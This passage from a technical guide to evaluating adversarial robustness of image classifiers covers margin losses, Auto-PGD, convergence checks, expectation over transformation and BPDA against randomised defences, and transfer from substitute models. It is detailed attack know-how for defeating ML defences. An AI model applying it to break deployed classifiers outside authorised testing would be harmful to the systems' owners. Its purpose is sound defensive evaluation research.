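When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so both terms almost vanish. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, they may round the result to exactly zero, and the sign step then leaves the input unchanged.

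Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%. The same method with a different loss and several target classes cut accuracy to 41.16%. Ordinary PGD also gave a much more realistic result once they divided all the raw scores by a constant. Dividing the scores changes no prediction, so the apparent robustness came from the scale of the scores.

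Margin losses compare the scores directly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is

CW = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y,

which is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident, but its value still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

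DLR = (max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z_first − z_third).

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 3 and 1. The CW loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, CW becomes −200 while DLR stays at −0.5. Cross-entropy becomes useless because the probability of the second class drops to about e^(−200), which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

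Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 deterministic models. With the PGD setting that worked best overall, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for CW and 50.47% for DLR. On some individual models, however, CW was a much weaker attack than DLR, leaving robust accuracy up to 21 points higher. It was never more than 5 points lower.

For randomised defences the order reversed, and cross-entropy gave a lower accuracy than DLR in all nine cases Croce and Hein tested. In three of them, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step, and cross-entropy was ahead by 0.6 to 2.8 points. The other six used energy-based classifiers whose randomness had little influence, so Croce and Hein attacked one version without averaging and reused its adversarial examples on the others. The gaps were wider there, up to 7.19% accuracy with cross-entropy against 12.63% with DLR, so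 randomness can't explain the whole advantage. Croce and Hein suggest that cross-entropy helps because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the image is first misclassified. An image well past the decision boundary is more likely to stay misclassified when the next draw moves the boundary.

A similar effect can appear in transfer. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 30 steps with the CW loss left accuracy at 46.8%, about as low as PGD with cross-entropy. When the examples were made on an independently trained copy, CW left accuracy at 78.7%, while 7 steps of PGD left it at 64.2%. Carlini and Wagner's original objective, which Dong and colleagues reproduce, gives no further gain once the image crosses the decision boundary. That probably explains part of the difference, though the step counts also differed. For a randomised target, a tester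 should run cross-entropy and at least one margin loss without this cut-off. The two losses have different scales, so the attacker cannot choose between the resulting images by comparing loss values, but can check which image fools more of the held-out source models.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t, so its L∞ step is −α · sign(∇L(θ, z, t)). Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, because with ImageNet's 1,000 classes an untargeted attack often only changes the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

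Targeted steps can also help when any misclassification counts as success. The attacker runs one attack for each of several wrong classes and keeps the best result, which explores directions that an untargeted attack might miss. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted DLR attack with five restarts against a targeted one that tried nine classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further for 35 of 36 models, by up to 12.48 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra runs, nine against five. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually slightly better.

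The nine targeted runs take several times as much computation as one untargeted run. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so there the attacker targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), also by Croce and Hein, replaces the fixed step size with a rule, so the number of steps is the only setting left to choose. It starts with a step of 2ε, which under L∞ is long enough to move every value with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its allowed range from any starting point. Large early steps search the whole allowed range, and smaller later steps refine the best image found so far.

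Each move combines the new gradient step with the previous move, at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and then projects the result. At fixed checkpoints APGD decides whether to halve the step. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run, and the gaps then shrink by 3 percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either condition holds:

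1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that overshoot, and the second detects an attack that is cycling without finding a higher loss. After halving the step size, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of 1/255.

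Because the schedule depends on the length of the run, a 100-step run explores for longer than a 50-step run, and its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A tester who wants to know whether more steps would help therefore has to start a new, longer run rather than extend the shorter one.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, covering three step sizes with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. The exceptions were mostly defences with misleading gradients, where PGD did best with its largest step and worked more like a random search. The average improvement from APGD's step rule was modest. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best overall PGD setting, a smaller difference than changing PGD's loss made. Other attacks have since adopted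 the rule. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) used it unchanged, with a CW loss, to attack 64 robust models.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) combined the two losses in one untargeted run. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, then switches to DLR. Variant B reverses the order. Variant A+ adds a few steps at the start of the main loop that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest score, and continues until the attack keeps picking the same classes. The table gives robust accuracy at L∞ ε = 8/255 for four networks of the same design. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

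| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | Seconds (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 68.27 | 37.43 | 272 |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 66.21 | 32.52 | 276 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 39.00 | 65.11 | 31.44 | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 38.94 | 64.72 | 31.40 | 275 |
| Variant B | 69.55 | 43.01 | 67.51 | 36.45 | 274 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29 | 38.81 | 64.02 | 31.28 | 1,938 |

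Across all twelve models in the study, A+ came within 0.01 to 0.70 points of the targeted attack. It took a seventh of the time on the CIFAR-10 network above, and roughly half the time on four further models where Al-Najjar and Jelasity used five restarts. Variant A changes only the first gradient but still improves on plain DLR, probably because APGD's first step is long, so that gradient determines where the search begins. All twelve models are deterministic, however, and cross-entropy beat DLR on every randomised defence that Croce and Hein tested, so a tester should not assume that a run ending with DLR is best for randomised defences.

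The library used to run an attack can also affect how well it performs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark called AttackBench in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. It scores 102 attacks by how close each comes to the best result of all the attacks combined, over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss function. A test report should therefore give the library and its settings as well as the name of the attack.

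### Signs that a run has not converged

The attacker can observe only the source model while crafting examples, so these checks all use it. The simplest is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original run was too short. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting success against the number of steps for at least a few images and running the attack until the curve is flat.

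*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns the convergence check into a number for each image. The attacker records the best loss so far at every step, then divides its change over the last 10 steps by its change over the whole run. A result of 1% or more means the attack is still making progress. For example, if the best loss rises from 0.5 to 4.5 and gains 0.2 of that in the last 10 steps, the result is 5% and the run needs more steps or larger ones. If the source model is random, the attacker should measure the loss as an average over the same draws each time, because a single lucky draw can set a record that later steps fail to beat, which makes the curve look flat too early.

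More steps won't fix a zero gradient. Pintor and colleagues flag any image whose gradient has zero norm or causes an error. Changing the loss or rescaling the scores helps if the network is merely overconfident. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker has to substitute an approximation.

PGD sometimes finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run, even when an earlier image had fooled the model and the last did not. AutoAttack had a related fault that directly affects transfer tests. If it found no adversarial example on the source model, it returned the original image, so the tester would submit that unaltered image to the target and count the correct answer as robustness. Saving the highest-loss image, as in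 the pseudocode above, fixes both faults.

A flat loss curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. To check for this, Pintor and colleagues remove the perturbation budget and keep only the limits on pixel values. The allowed images then include examples of every class, so an attack that still fails is faulty, and they recommend changing the loss. A budget slightly above 0.5 is large enough for this check because, as Mądry and colleagues observe, it lets an attacker turn any picture into the same uniform grey. When all the images are identical, a deterministic classifier can get at most 10% of a balanced ten-class test set right. If PGD leaves accuracy above 10% at that budget, it has therefore missed adversarial examples.

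## Attacking a defence that draws new randomness for each input

PGD computes its gradients on a source model, but a defence that draws new randomness for each input never uses the same model twice. An attacker who has the network's weights can use as the source the undefended network, the network with one fixed draw of the defence, or the network with a fixed set of draws. The attacker can also sample new draws at every step of the attack. Xie and colleagues tested their own defence, random resizing and padding, against attacks using the first three source models, and it looked strong. Athalye and colleagues then sampled new draws at every step, and the defence's accuracy fell to zero.

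### Three source models for one defence

The defence picks a random resize-and-pad pattern for each image, so Xie and colleagues ran each defended network three times on their 5,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the accuracy. They varied the source model to represent three attackers:

- **Undefended network.** The attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.
- **One fixed draw.** The attacker knows the range of sizes and positions, but not which pattern the defence will pick. The source model always places the 299-pixel image in the centre of the frame, with 16 rows or columns of zeros on each side.
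- **21 fixed draws.** The attacker knows the same facts, but tries to defeat 21 patterns together. These combine five sizes with five positions, except that the largest size fills the frame and has only one position. This attack was slow, so Xie and colleagues ran it on 500 of the photographs.

They used FGSM with L∞ budgets of 2, 5 and 10 out of 255, and two iterative attacks that look for a small L2 change, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. They did not use PGD. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 in per cent, first on the attacker's source model and then on the defended network. (The paper calls the attacker's copy the "target model", the reverse of the usual meaning.)

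| Attack | Undefended: source | Defended | One draw: source | Defended | 21 draws: source | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 35.1 | 63.8 | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1 | 54.5 | 32.4 | 53.9 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 51.8 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 81.3 |
| CW | 0 | 96.9 | 1.1 | 97.4 | 0.6 | 62.9 |

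When the attacker used the undefended network, CW reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, but the defended model still scored 96.9%, compared with 97.3% on unaltered photographs. Knowing the range of patterns didn't help an attacker who used only one of them. With 21 draws, CW became much stronger, and FGSM did nearly as much damage to unseen patterns as to the attacker's own.

Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples rarely transfer between randomisation patterns, and attributed the especially weak transfer from iterative attacks to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that DeepFool and CW make only small changes to the input, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these tests. Including PGD would have helped, because it is also iterative but can still use the whole perturbation budget.

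Two smaller experiments on the same 500 photographs suggest that the attacks failed in large part because their small perturbations were easily disrupted. In one, the source model took images of 330 pixels and the defended network always enlarged them to 331. Even without randomness, Inception-v3 classified 97.8% of the CW images correctly. An attacker who knew about the extra pixel could have computed gradients through the enlargement. In the other experiment, the source model used three of the four ways to pad a 330-pixel image to 331, and the defended network used the fourth. Accuracy was 97.2% under DeepFool, 70.2% under CW and 38.8% under FGSM at ε = 10. A random change of brightness, with no resizing or padding, also restored accuracy on DeepFool images to 79.4%.

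Xie and colleagues also added the defence to a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. With 21 draws, this combination kept 86.1% accuracy under CW and 87.9% under FGSM at ε = 10. The FGSM result provides little evidence about the effect of randomness, because the source model itself kept 86.6%.

### Adding random noise to a filtered image

Sharad and colleagues included BIM, PGD's predecessor, in their gray-box test, where the attacker knows the network but not the defence. They first put only a "squeezer", a filter that removes fine detail, in front of the network. One squeezer, bit-depth reduction, rounds each colour value to fewer levels. Another, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They then repeated the test with random noise added before the squeezer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

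| Images and squeezer | BIM, no noise | BIM, noise | Unaltered, no noise | Unaltered, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit depth | 13 | 47.27 | 94.55 | 85.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 56 | 66.23 | 89.29 | 86.80 |
| ImageNet, 5-bit depth | 0 | 54.97 | 69.40 | 63.00 |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 28 | 62.49 | 65.40 | 57.00 |
| MNIST, 1-bit depth | 87 | 84.06 | 99.33 | 99.31 |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 16 | 25.53 | 99.28 | 97.54 |

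Noise helped most where the squeezer did little by itself. On ImageNet, noise without a squeezer gave 56.33% accuracy, slightly better than noise with 5-bit rounding, so the rounding gave no visible benefit. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to 2×2 median smoothing raised accuracy on the BIM images from 56% to 66.23%.

On MNIST with 1-bit depth, noise lowered accuracy from 87% to 84.06%. This squeezer turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5, which already removes most small changes. The noise moved each value by up to 0.2, so it could push any pixel between 0.3 and 0.7 across the threshold.

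Each BIM figure comes from only 100 images. Averaging over 200 runs removes most of the variation caused by the noise, but none caused by the choice of images. The three-point drop on MNIST could therefore disappear with another sample, but the gains under 5-bit rounding are too large to. On ImageNet with median smoothing and noise, accuracy was higher on the BIM images than on unaltered ones. This can happen because the adversarial examples are made from photographs that the network classifies correctly, while the unaltered set also includes some it gets wrong.

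### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who knows how the defence makes its random choices can do better than fixing a few draws in advance. With expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and three co-authors introduced in 2017, the attacker searches for an image that works on average over the whole distribution of draws.

Let L_r(z) be the loss on image z when the defence uses draw r. The attacker cannot choose r, so EOT maximises the expected loss over all images z within the perturbation budget:

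J(z) = E_r[L_r(z)].

An expectation is a weighted average over the possible draws. The gradient of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the gradients, so

∇J(z) = E_r[∇L_r(z)].

Computing this exactly could take thousands of gradients per step. Instead, the attacker samples K draws r₁, …, r_K and averages their gradients:

ĝ(z) = (1/K) Σₖ ∇L_{rₖ}(z).

Averaging the gradient over K independent draws gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gradient, and the error shrinks as K grows. Suppose one entry of the gradient has variance σ² across draws. Because the draws are independent, the sum of K gradients has variance Kσ² in that entry. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

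The attacker only has to estimate an average over the patterns the defence can produce, and the number of patterns does not appear in this formula. If the gradients vary by the same amount, ten draws give as good an estimate for a defence with a billion patterns as for one with a dozen. The attacker therefore does not need to attack all 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues had called computationally impossible.

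In the PGD loop, EOT changes only the gradient:

```
repeat T times:
    total ← 0
    repeat K times:
        r ← new draw from the defence's distribution
        total ← total + gradient of L_r(z) with respect to z
    z ← project(z + α · direction(total / K))
```

Under L∞, the attacker has to average the gradients first and then take the sign. Suppose a defence has two equally likely draws, and the gradient for one pixel value is +1 under the first and −3 under the second. The average gradient is −1, so the pixel should move down by α. This lowers the loss by α on the first draw and raises it by 3α on the second, an average gain of α. Taking signs first gives +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the pixel doesn't move. If the first draw came up 60% of the time, the average gradient would still be negative, at −0.6, but the average sign would be +0.2, and the pixel would move the wrong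 way.

Running more PGD steps with one draw each doesn't solve this. In the example with equally likely draws, about half of the steps would go up and half down, so the pixel value would wander at random. Averaging K = 16 draws per step reduces the typical error from 2 to 0.5. The averaged gradient then points the wrong way about 1% of the time and is exactly zero about 3% of the time.

### What EOT did to random resizing and dropped neurons

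Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the random resizing defence on Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. The best attack by Xie and colleagues had left 32.8% accuracy with a larger budget of 10/255.

Both attackers had the network's weights and knew the range of patterns, so extra knowledge does not explain the drop from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, as the earlier attack adapted its images to 21 fixed patterns and these images worked less well on the others. New draws at every step prevent this. For example, an attack with 40 steps and ten draws per step samples 400 patterns. FGSM also takes only one step, so some of the improvement probably comes from the better optimiser.

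Xie and colleagues had earlier entered the defence in a public contest, combining it with adversarial training and averaging the prediction over 30 random patterns. It finished second of 107 teams against 156 attacks, while the same adversarially trained network without the random layers ranked 56th. Withstanding many attacks is weak evidence of security if none of them was designed to account for the defence.

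EOT works the same way on randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons for each prediction and is more likely to keep those with large values. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding when the defence divided by numbers close to zero.

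Attack libraries sometimes use the name EOT for an average that is not taken over a defence's random draws. In *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch library, the attack averages gradient estimates from 300 random points near the image. This smoothing is useful because the network's jagged loss makes ordinary gradients misleading, but the network itself has no randomness. A tester should therefore check what a library's EOT option samples.

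### Backward pass differentiable approximation

EOT needs a gradient for each draw, but some defences contain steps with no useful gradient, the simplest being rounding. A 4-bit squeezer rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/15, so 0.62 and 0.63 both become 9/15, or 0.60. Because a small change in the input doesn't change the output, the gradient through the squeezer is zero, and PGD doesn't change the image.

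Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, replaces only the gradient of such a step. Write the defended network as f(g(z)), where g is the squeezer and f is the classifier. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the real squeezer and the classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, g(z).
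3. Pass this gradient back through a differentiable substitute for g to get a gradient for the image.

When g returns an image close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which passes the gradient back unchanged. Suppose a pixel value of 0.62 is squeezed to 0.60, where the gradient of the loss is 2. The attacker then uses 2 as the gradient at 0.62. Each step raises the pixel by α, and after it passes 0.633 the squeezer rounds it to the next level, so the approximate gradient gave the right direction even though it was wrong for each tiny change.

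Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass in BPDA has to use the real function. When they used the differentiable substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another. For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to get a gradient for each random draw, then averages the gradients as in EOT.

Sharad and colleagues used these methods to attack three randomised defences with full knowledge of each defence. Cropping-rescaling classifies random crops of the image and is differentiable, so EOT was enough. They used BPDA against region-based classification, which samples points around the image. Their own defence, noise followed by bit-depth reduction, required both methods. They gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a random wrong class as its target and recorded the probability that the defended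 network assigned to this class.

The attacks defeated all three defences, but more randomness made them slower. Without randomness, fewer than 20 steps raised the target's probability to 0.8. The step counts for a probability of 0.6 were:

| Defence | Steps to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Cropping-rescaling | about 20, 35 or 50, depending on crop size |
| Region-based, noise up to 0.1 | 35 |
| Region-based, noise up to 0.2 | 100 |
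| Noise and bit-depth reduction, noise up to 0.1 | 45 |
| Noise and bit-depth reduction, noise up to 0.2 | 140 |

Step counts understate the extra computation when the attacker averages several gradients per step. Randomness also increased the change to the input that the attack needed. Sharad and colleagues could fool the versions without randomness, with high confidence, using a normalised L2 change below 0.02. With noise of up to 0.2, they needed more than 0.035 for both region-based classification and their own defence. A test that limited the change to a value between those two would have shown some robustness, although the attack succeeds with a larger change.

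### BaRT and the cost of a poor approximation

Raff and colleagues published the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. It applies many random changes to each image in random order, including blurs, noise, crops, colour shifts and JPEG compression. They reported robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. Some of the changes have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with BPDA, training a small network to imitate each change.

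Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested whether that attack was strong enough. They could not get the original code or weights, so they built their own BaRT, which applied ten random changes to each image, and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT at an L∞ budget of 16/255 and varied only how the gradient passed back through the defence. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 images for a version with 26 types of change and one with only the 21 differentiable types.

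| Gradient through the defence | All 26 types | 21 differentiable types |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
| Imitation networks | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity function | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.24 | 26.06 |

Attacking the differentiable version of the defence with exact gradients cut accuracy from 65.28% to 26.06%. For the full version, Sitawarin and colleagues still needed imitation networks, but only for the few changes without gradients. These networks worked even worse than the identity function, which ignores what the changes do.

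The design of the imitation networks explains part of this failure. In images 224 pixels wide, each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but a random crop enlarged back to full size can move a pixel much further. Sitawarin and colleagues had also trained the networks on clean images, as the original recipe required, but during the attack the networks received images that earlier steps had already changed. With ten changes in sequence, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

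Even with exact gradients, the attack on this defence failed for a quarter of the images. Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether the remaining robustness was real. They made a similar defence as strong as they could, using only differentiable changes, and designed a stronger attack. On Imagenette, the defence's accuracy was 70.79% under standard EOT and 6.34% under the new attack, while a network with ordinary adversarial training kept 37.10% at the same budget. The two attacks differed much less on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under standard EOT and 29.91% under the new attack.

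The new attack has three main parts. Its loss is the CW margin, computed on the network's raw scores averaged over the draws. Its gradient gives more weight to the skip connections in a residual network, the paths that carry a signal past a block of layers. Its optimiser combines several momentum terms, so that earlier steps smooth out the noise in the current one. The defence kept 51% accuracy when the attack ran without momentum, and 23% when it used the new optimiser with the old loss.

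The attack also applied the random changes in the same order for all draws within a step. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy but slightly biased, because each step covers only one order. Adding this change alone to standard EOT lowered accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe an attack on a randomised defence as a transfer attack, even when the attacker knows everything except the next random draw. The draws the attacker samples act as source models, and the defence's next draw is the target. The team therefore tried four techniques from research on transfer between different networks. Only one, which puts extra weight on skip connections, helped at every setting. The other three usually weakened the attack.

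The results also show why an attacker shouldn't stop at the first misclassification. AutoAttack combined with EOT left 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette, far more than standard EOT did. One reason is that its component attacks usually stop once the image fools the model, but a randomised classifier may have been fooled only because of one favourable random draw.

### How many draws to average

The error shrinks as σ/√K, but σ depends on the defence, so the formula alone doesn't give the number of draws an attack needs. A tester can find a sufficient K by increasing it until accuracy stops falling. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) did this for the defence of the same name, which puts a small trained filter in front of an unchanged classifier and picks the filter at random from a set of four for each prediction. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that their gradients point in different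 directions, so averaging the gradients should give an attacker a weak signal.

The main results used five draws per step. An appendix reports the attack repeated on a ViT-B/16 network with 10 and 20 draws. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| L∞ budget | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96 | 77.20 | 76.14 |
| 2/255 | 74.55 | 64.50 | 60.79 |
| 4/255 | 57.62 | 44.39 | 38.57 |
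| 8/255 | 37.51 | 24.81 | 18.47 |

At 4/255, the budget used for the main results, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 19 points, to 38.57%. Almost six of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20, so more draws would probably lower accuracy further. The main results, which Guesmi and Shafique use to compare DRIFT with other defences, therefore overstate its robustness. Accuracy at 1/255 was 81.96%, higher than the 80.48% they report for unaltered images, so the sweep may have used a different set of photographs.

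With only four filters, an attacker who has them doesn't need to sample. Computing one gradient through each filter and averaging them gives the exact expected gradient. Five random draws take more computation and miss at least one filter 77% of the time. Ten draws miss at least one 22% of the time, and 20 draws about 1%. If the choice of filter is the only randomness in DRIFT, the exact average would have been stronger than any attack in the table and taken less computation.

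Guesmi and Shafique also measured transfer between single filters, again at 4/255 on ViT-B/16. Adversarial examples made through one filter left accuracy at 71% to 77% on the others. They took this as evidence that different gradients prevent transfer. The result shows that an attacker should not rely on one draw, but an image can be optimised against several filters together. If the four filters' gradients are all at right angles to each other and equally long, a small L2 step along their average raises the loss on every filter, at half the rate of a step aimed at that filter alone. The attack is therefore slower and may need a larger budget.

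Replacing the filters' exact gradients with the identity function weakened the attack, as it had for BaRT. Accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 64.17% with BPDA and EOT, compared with 56.74% with EOT alone. The same happened on the other three networks that Guesmi and Shafique tested. Adding an adaptive method does not strengthen an attack if it replaces a correct gradient with an approximate one.

A flat curve over K does not prove that an attack has converged either. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the number of draws against their tuned defence on Imagenette, with 200 steps each time:

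| What the attack averages | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss of each draw (standard EOT) | 74.81 | 74.46 | 76.06 |
| Class probabilities, then cross-entropy | 73.82 | 70.71 | 68.51 |
| Raw scores, then margin | 70.67 | 66.59 | 62.48 |
| Raw scores, then margin, with more weight on skip connections | 66.93 | 62.57 | 59.61 |

Standard EOT did not improve with four times as many draws. A tester who ran only this attack would have concluded that five draws were enough and that about 75% of the images were safe. The other versions kept improving as K increased, and the full attack reduced the share of safe images to 6.34%. Averaging the scores or probabilities first also fits this defence better, because the defence itself averages class probabilities over 20 draws before it answers. This reason does not apply to a defence that uses one draw per answer, so a tester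 should try both orders there.

Within a fixed computing time, taking more steps also means using fewer draws per step, because an attack computes roughly T × K gradients. With ten draws per step, increasing the steps from 200 to 800 lowered accuracy from 73.36% to 71.70% for standard EOT, and from 63.75% to 51.68% for the version with more weight on skip connections. Sitawarin and colleagues report that even their best attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off, whereas the tests of BaRT and DRIFT used 40.

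## Building substitute models when the defended version is hidden

EOT works because the attacker can sample the defence on the real network. If the owner hides the weights, mask or key, the attacker can still follow the published training method and train other networks with different random choices. The attacker runs PGD on these source models and submits the resulting images to the hidden target.

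### Training source models and attacking them together

The tester plays both sides, so the target's secrets have to stay out of every step before the last.

1. Train M source models with the known architecture, data and defence, using a new seed and a new mask or key for each.
2. Train two or three more in the same way and set them aside for validation.
3. Run PGD on each source model and submit the images to that same model. If most of them fail, the gradients are unusable, and a failure on the target would mean little.
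4. Run PGD on all the source models jointly, choosing the loss, step size and number of steps that work best on the validation models.
5. Submit one image per original to the target, and repeat with several targets that have independent secrets.

The joint attack maximises a weighted average of the source models' losses:

J(δ) = Σₘ wₘ L(θₘ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and Σₘ wₘ = 1.

The weights wₘ are all 1/M unless the attacker has reason to think that one source model is closer to the target. This is EOT with the average taken over training runs instead of draws. Each new source model requires a whole training run, whereas a new draw requires only one gradient, so M is small. The attack can then overfit its M models, as Xie and colleagues' attack overfitted its 21 patterns.

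Cross-entropy also weights the substitute models unevenly. With two classes, the gradient of a model's loss is proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability it gives to the correct class. A model with p_y = 0.99 contributes with a factor of 0.01, while one that the image has already fooled, with p_y = 0.1, contributes with a factor of 0.9. The joint step therefore mostly follows the models that are already fooled. Averaging a margin loss instead avoids this.

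### Random Mask: a new seed or a new mask

Luo and colleagues delete a pattern of neurons, called the mask, before training a network. They tested whether hiding both the mask and the weights gives more protection than hiding the weights alone. They applied masks to the early layers of a ResNet-18, attacked one trained network and submitted the resulting images to networks with a new seed or a new mask. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each CIFAR-10 target classified correctly.

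| Target | Source: undefended | Source: 50% deleted | Source: 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, new seed | 13.91 | 20.90 | 28.42 |
| 50% deleted, new seed | 28.83 | 20.22 | 23.24 |
| 50% deleted, new mask | 28.91 | 19.37 | 22.11 |
| 70% deleted, new seed | 49.14 | 31.30 | 23.26 |
| 70% deleted, new mask | 48.23 | 31.77 | 23.54 |

When the source model had the same share of neurons deleted as the target, using a new mask instead of a new seed changed the result by less than one point. There are very many possible masks, but the networks they produce make much the same mistakes. Knowing the type of defence mattered far more. Against the target with 70% of its neurons deleted, attacks built on an undefended source left about twice as many images correctly classified as attacks built on a masked source.

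This casts doubt on the paper's headline result, in which a network with 85% of its early neurons deleted classified 90.30% of images correctly under PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 86.00% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker used an undefended source model. The masked network scored 90.08% on unaltered images, so the attack had no visible effect on it. Luo and colleagues did not report results from a masked source model for this network. When they directly attacked the networks with 50% and 70% of these neurons deleted, PGD at the same budget reduced accuracy to 0.42% and 3.28%, respectively.

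The gray-box table has its own weaknesses, since Luo and colleagues made its images with FGSM, not PGD, and used a large budget of 16/255. They observed that PGD images made against masked networks at budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 often fooled people too, so some of those images may no longer belong to their original class.

### When more steps overfit the source

PGD on a masked source might have lowered the gray-box figures further, but more steps do not always improve transfer. Luo and colleagues also attacked an undefended DenseNet-121 with both methods at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on ResNet-18 targets with different shares of their neurons deleted. PGD took 20 steps of 1/255. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 images that the targets still classified correctly.

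| Early neurons deleted in the target | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.91 | 2.96 |
| 30% | 23.29 | 14.53 |
| 50% | 30.86 | 26.50 |
| 70% | 48.57 | 47.76 |
| 85% | 65.27 | 69.40 |
| 90% | 79.93 | 83.08 |

PGD was much stronger than FGSM against the ordinary network, but its advantage shrank as the target became less like the source, and FGSM did more damage to the targets with 85% or more deleted. Overfitting to the source would produce this pattern. The size of the change may also contribute, because FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full 16/255, while PGD moves a value by less if its gradient keeps changing sign.

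The source's gradient has a part c that the target shares and a part u that belongs to the source alone. Only movement along c helps against the target. FGSM takes one step along both. PGD can overfit to the source because it recomputes the gradient many times and can adapt the image to fine details of the source's loss. More of the perturbation budget then goes to changes that affect only the source.

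Averaging over M source models leaves c unchanged. If the models' individual parts are independent and equally large, averaging shrinks u by a factor of √M, to about a third of its size with ten models. Averaging does not remove peculiarities that all the source models share. For example, ten undefended networks would all lack the effects of deleting neurons.

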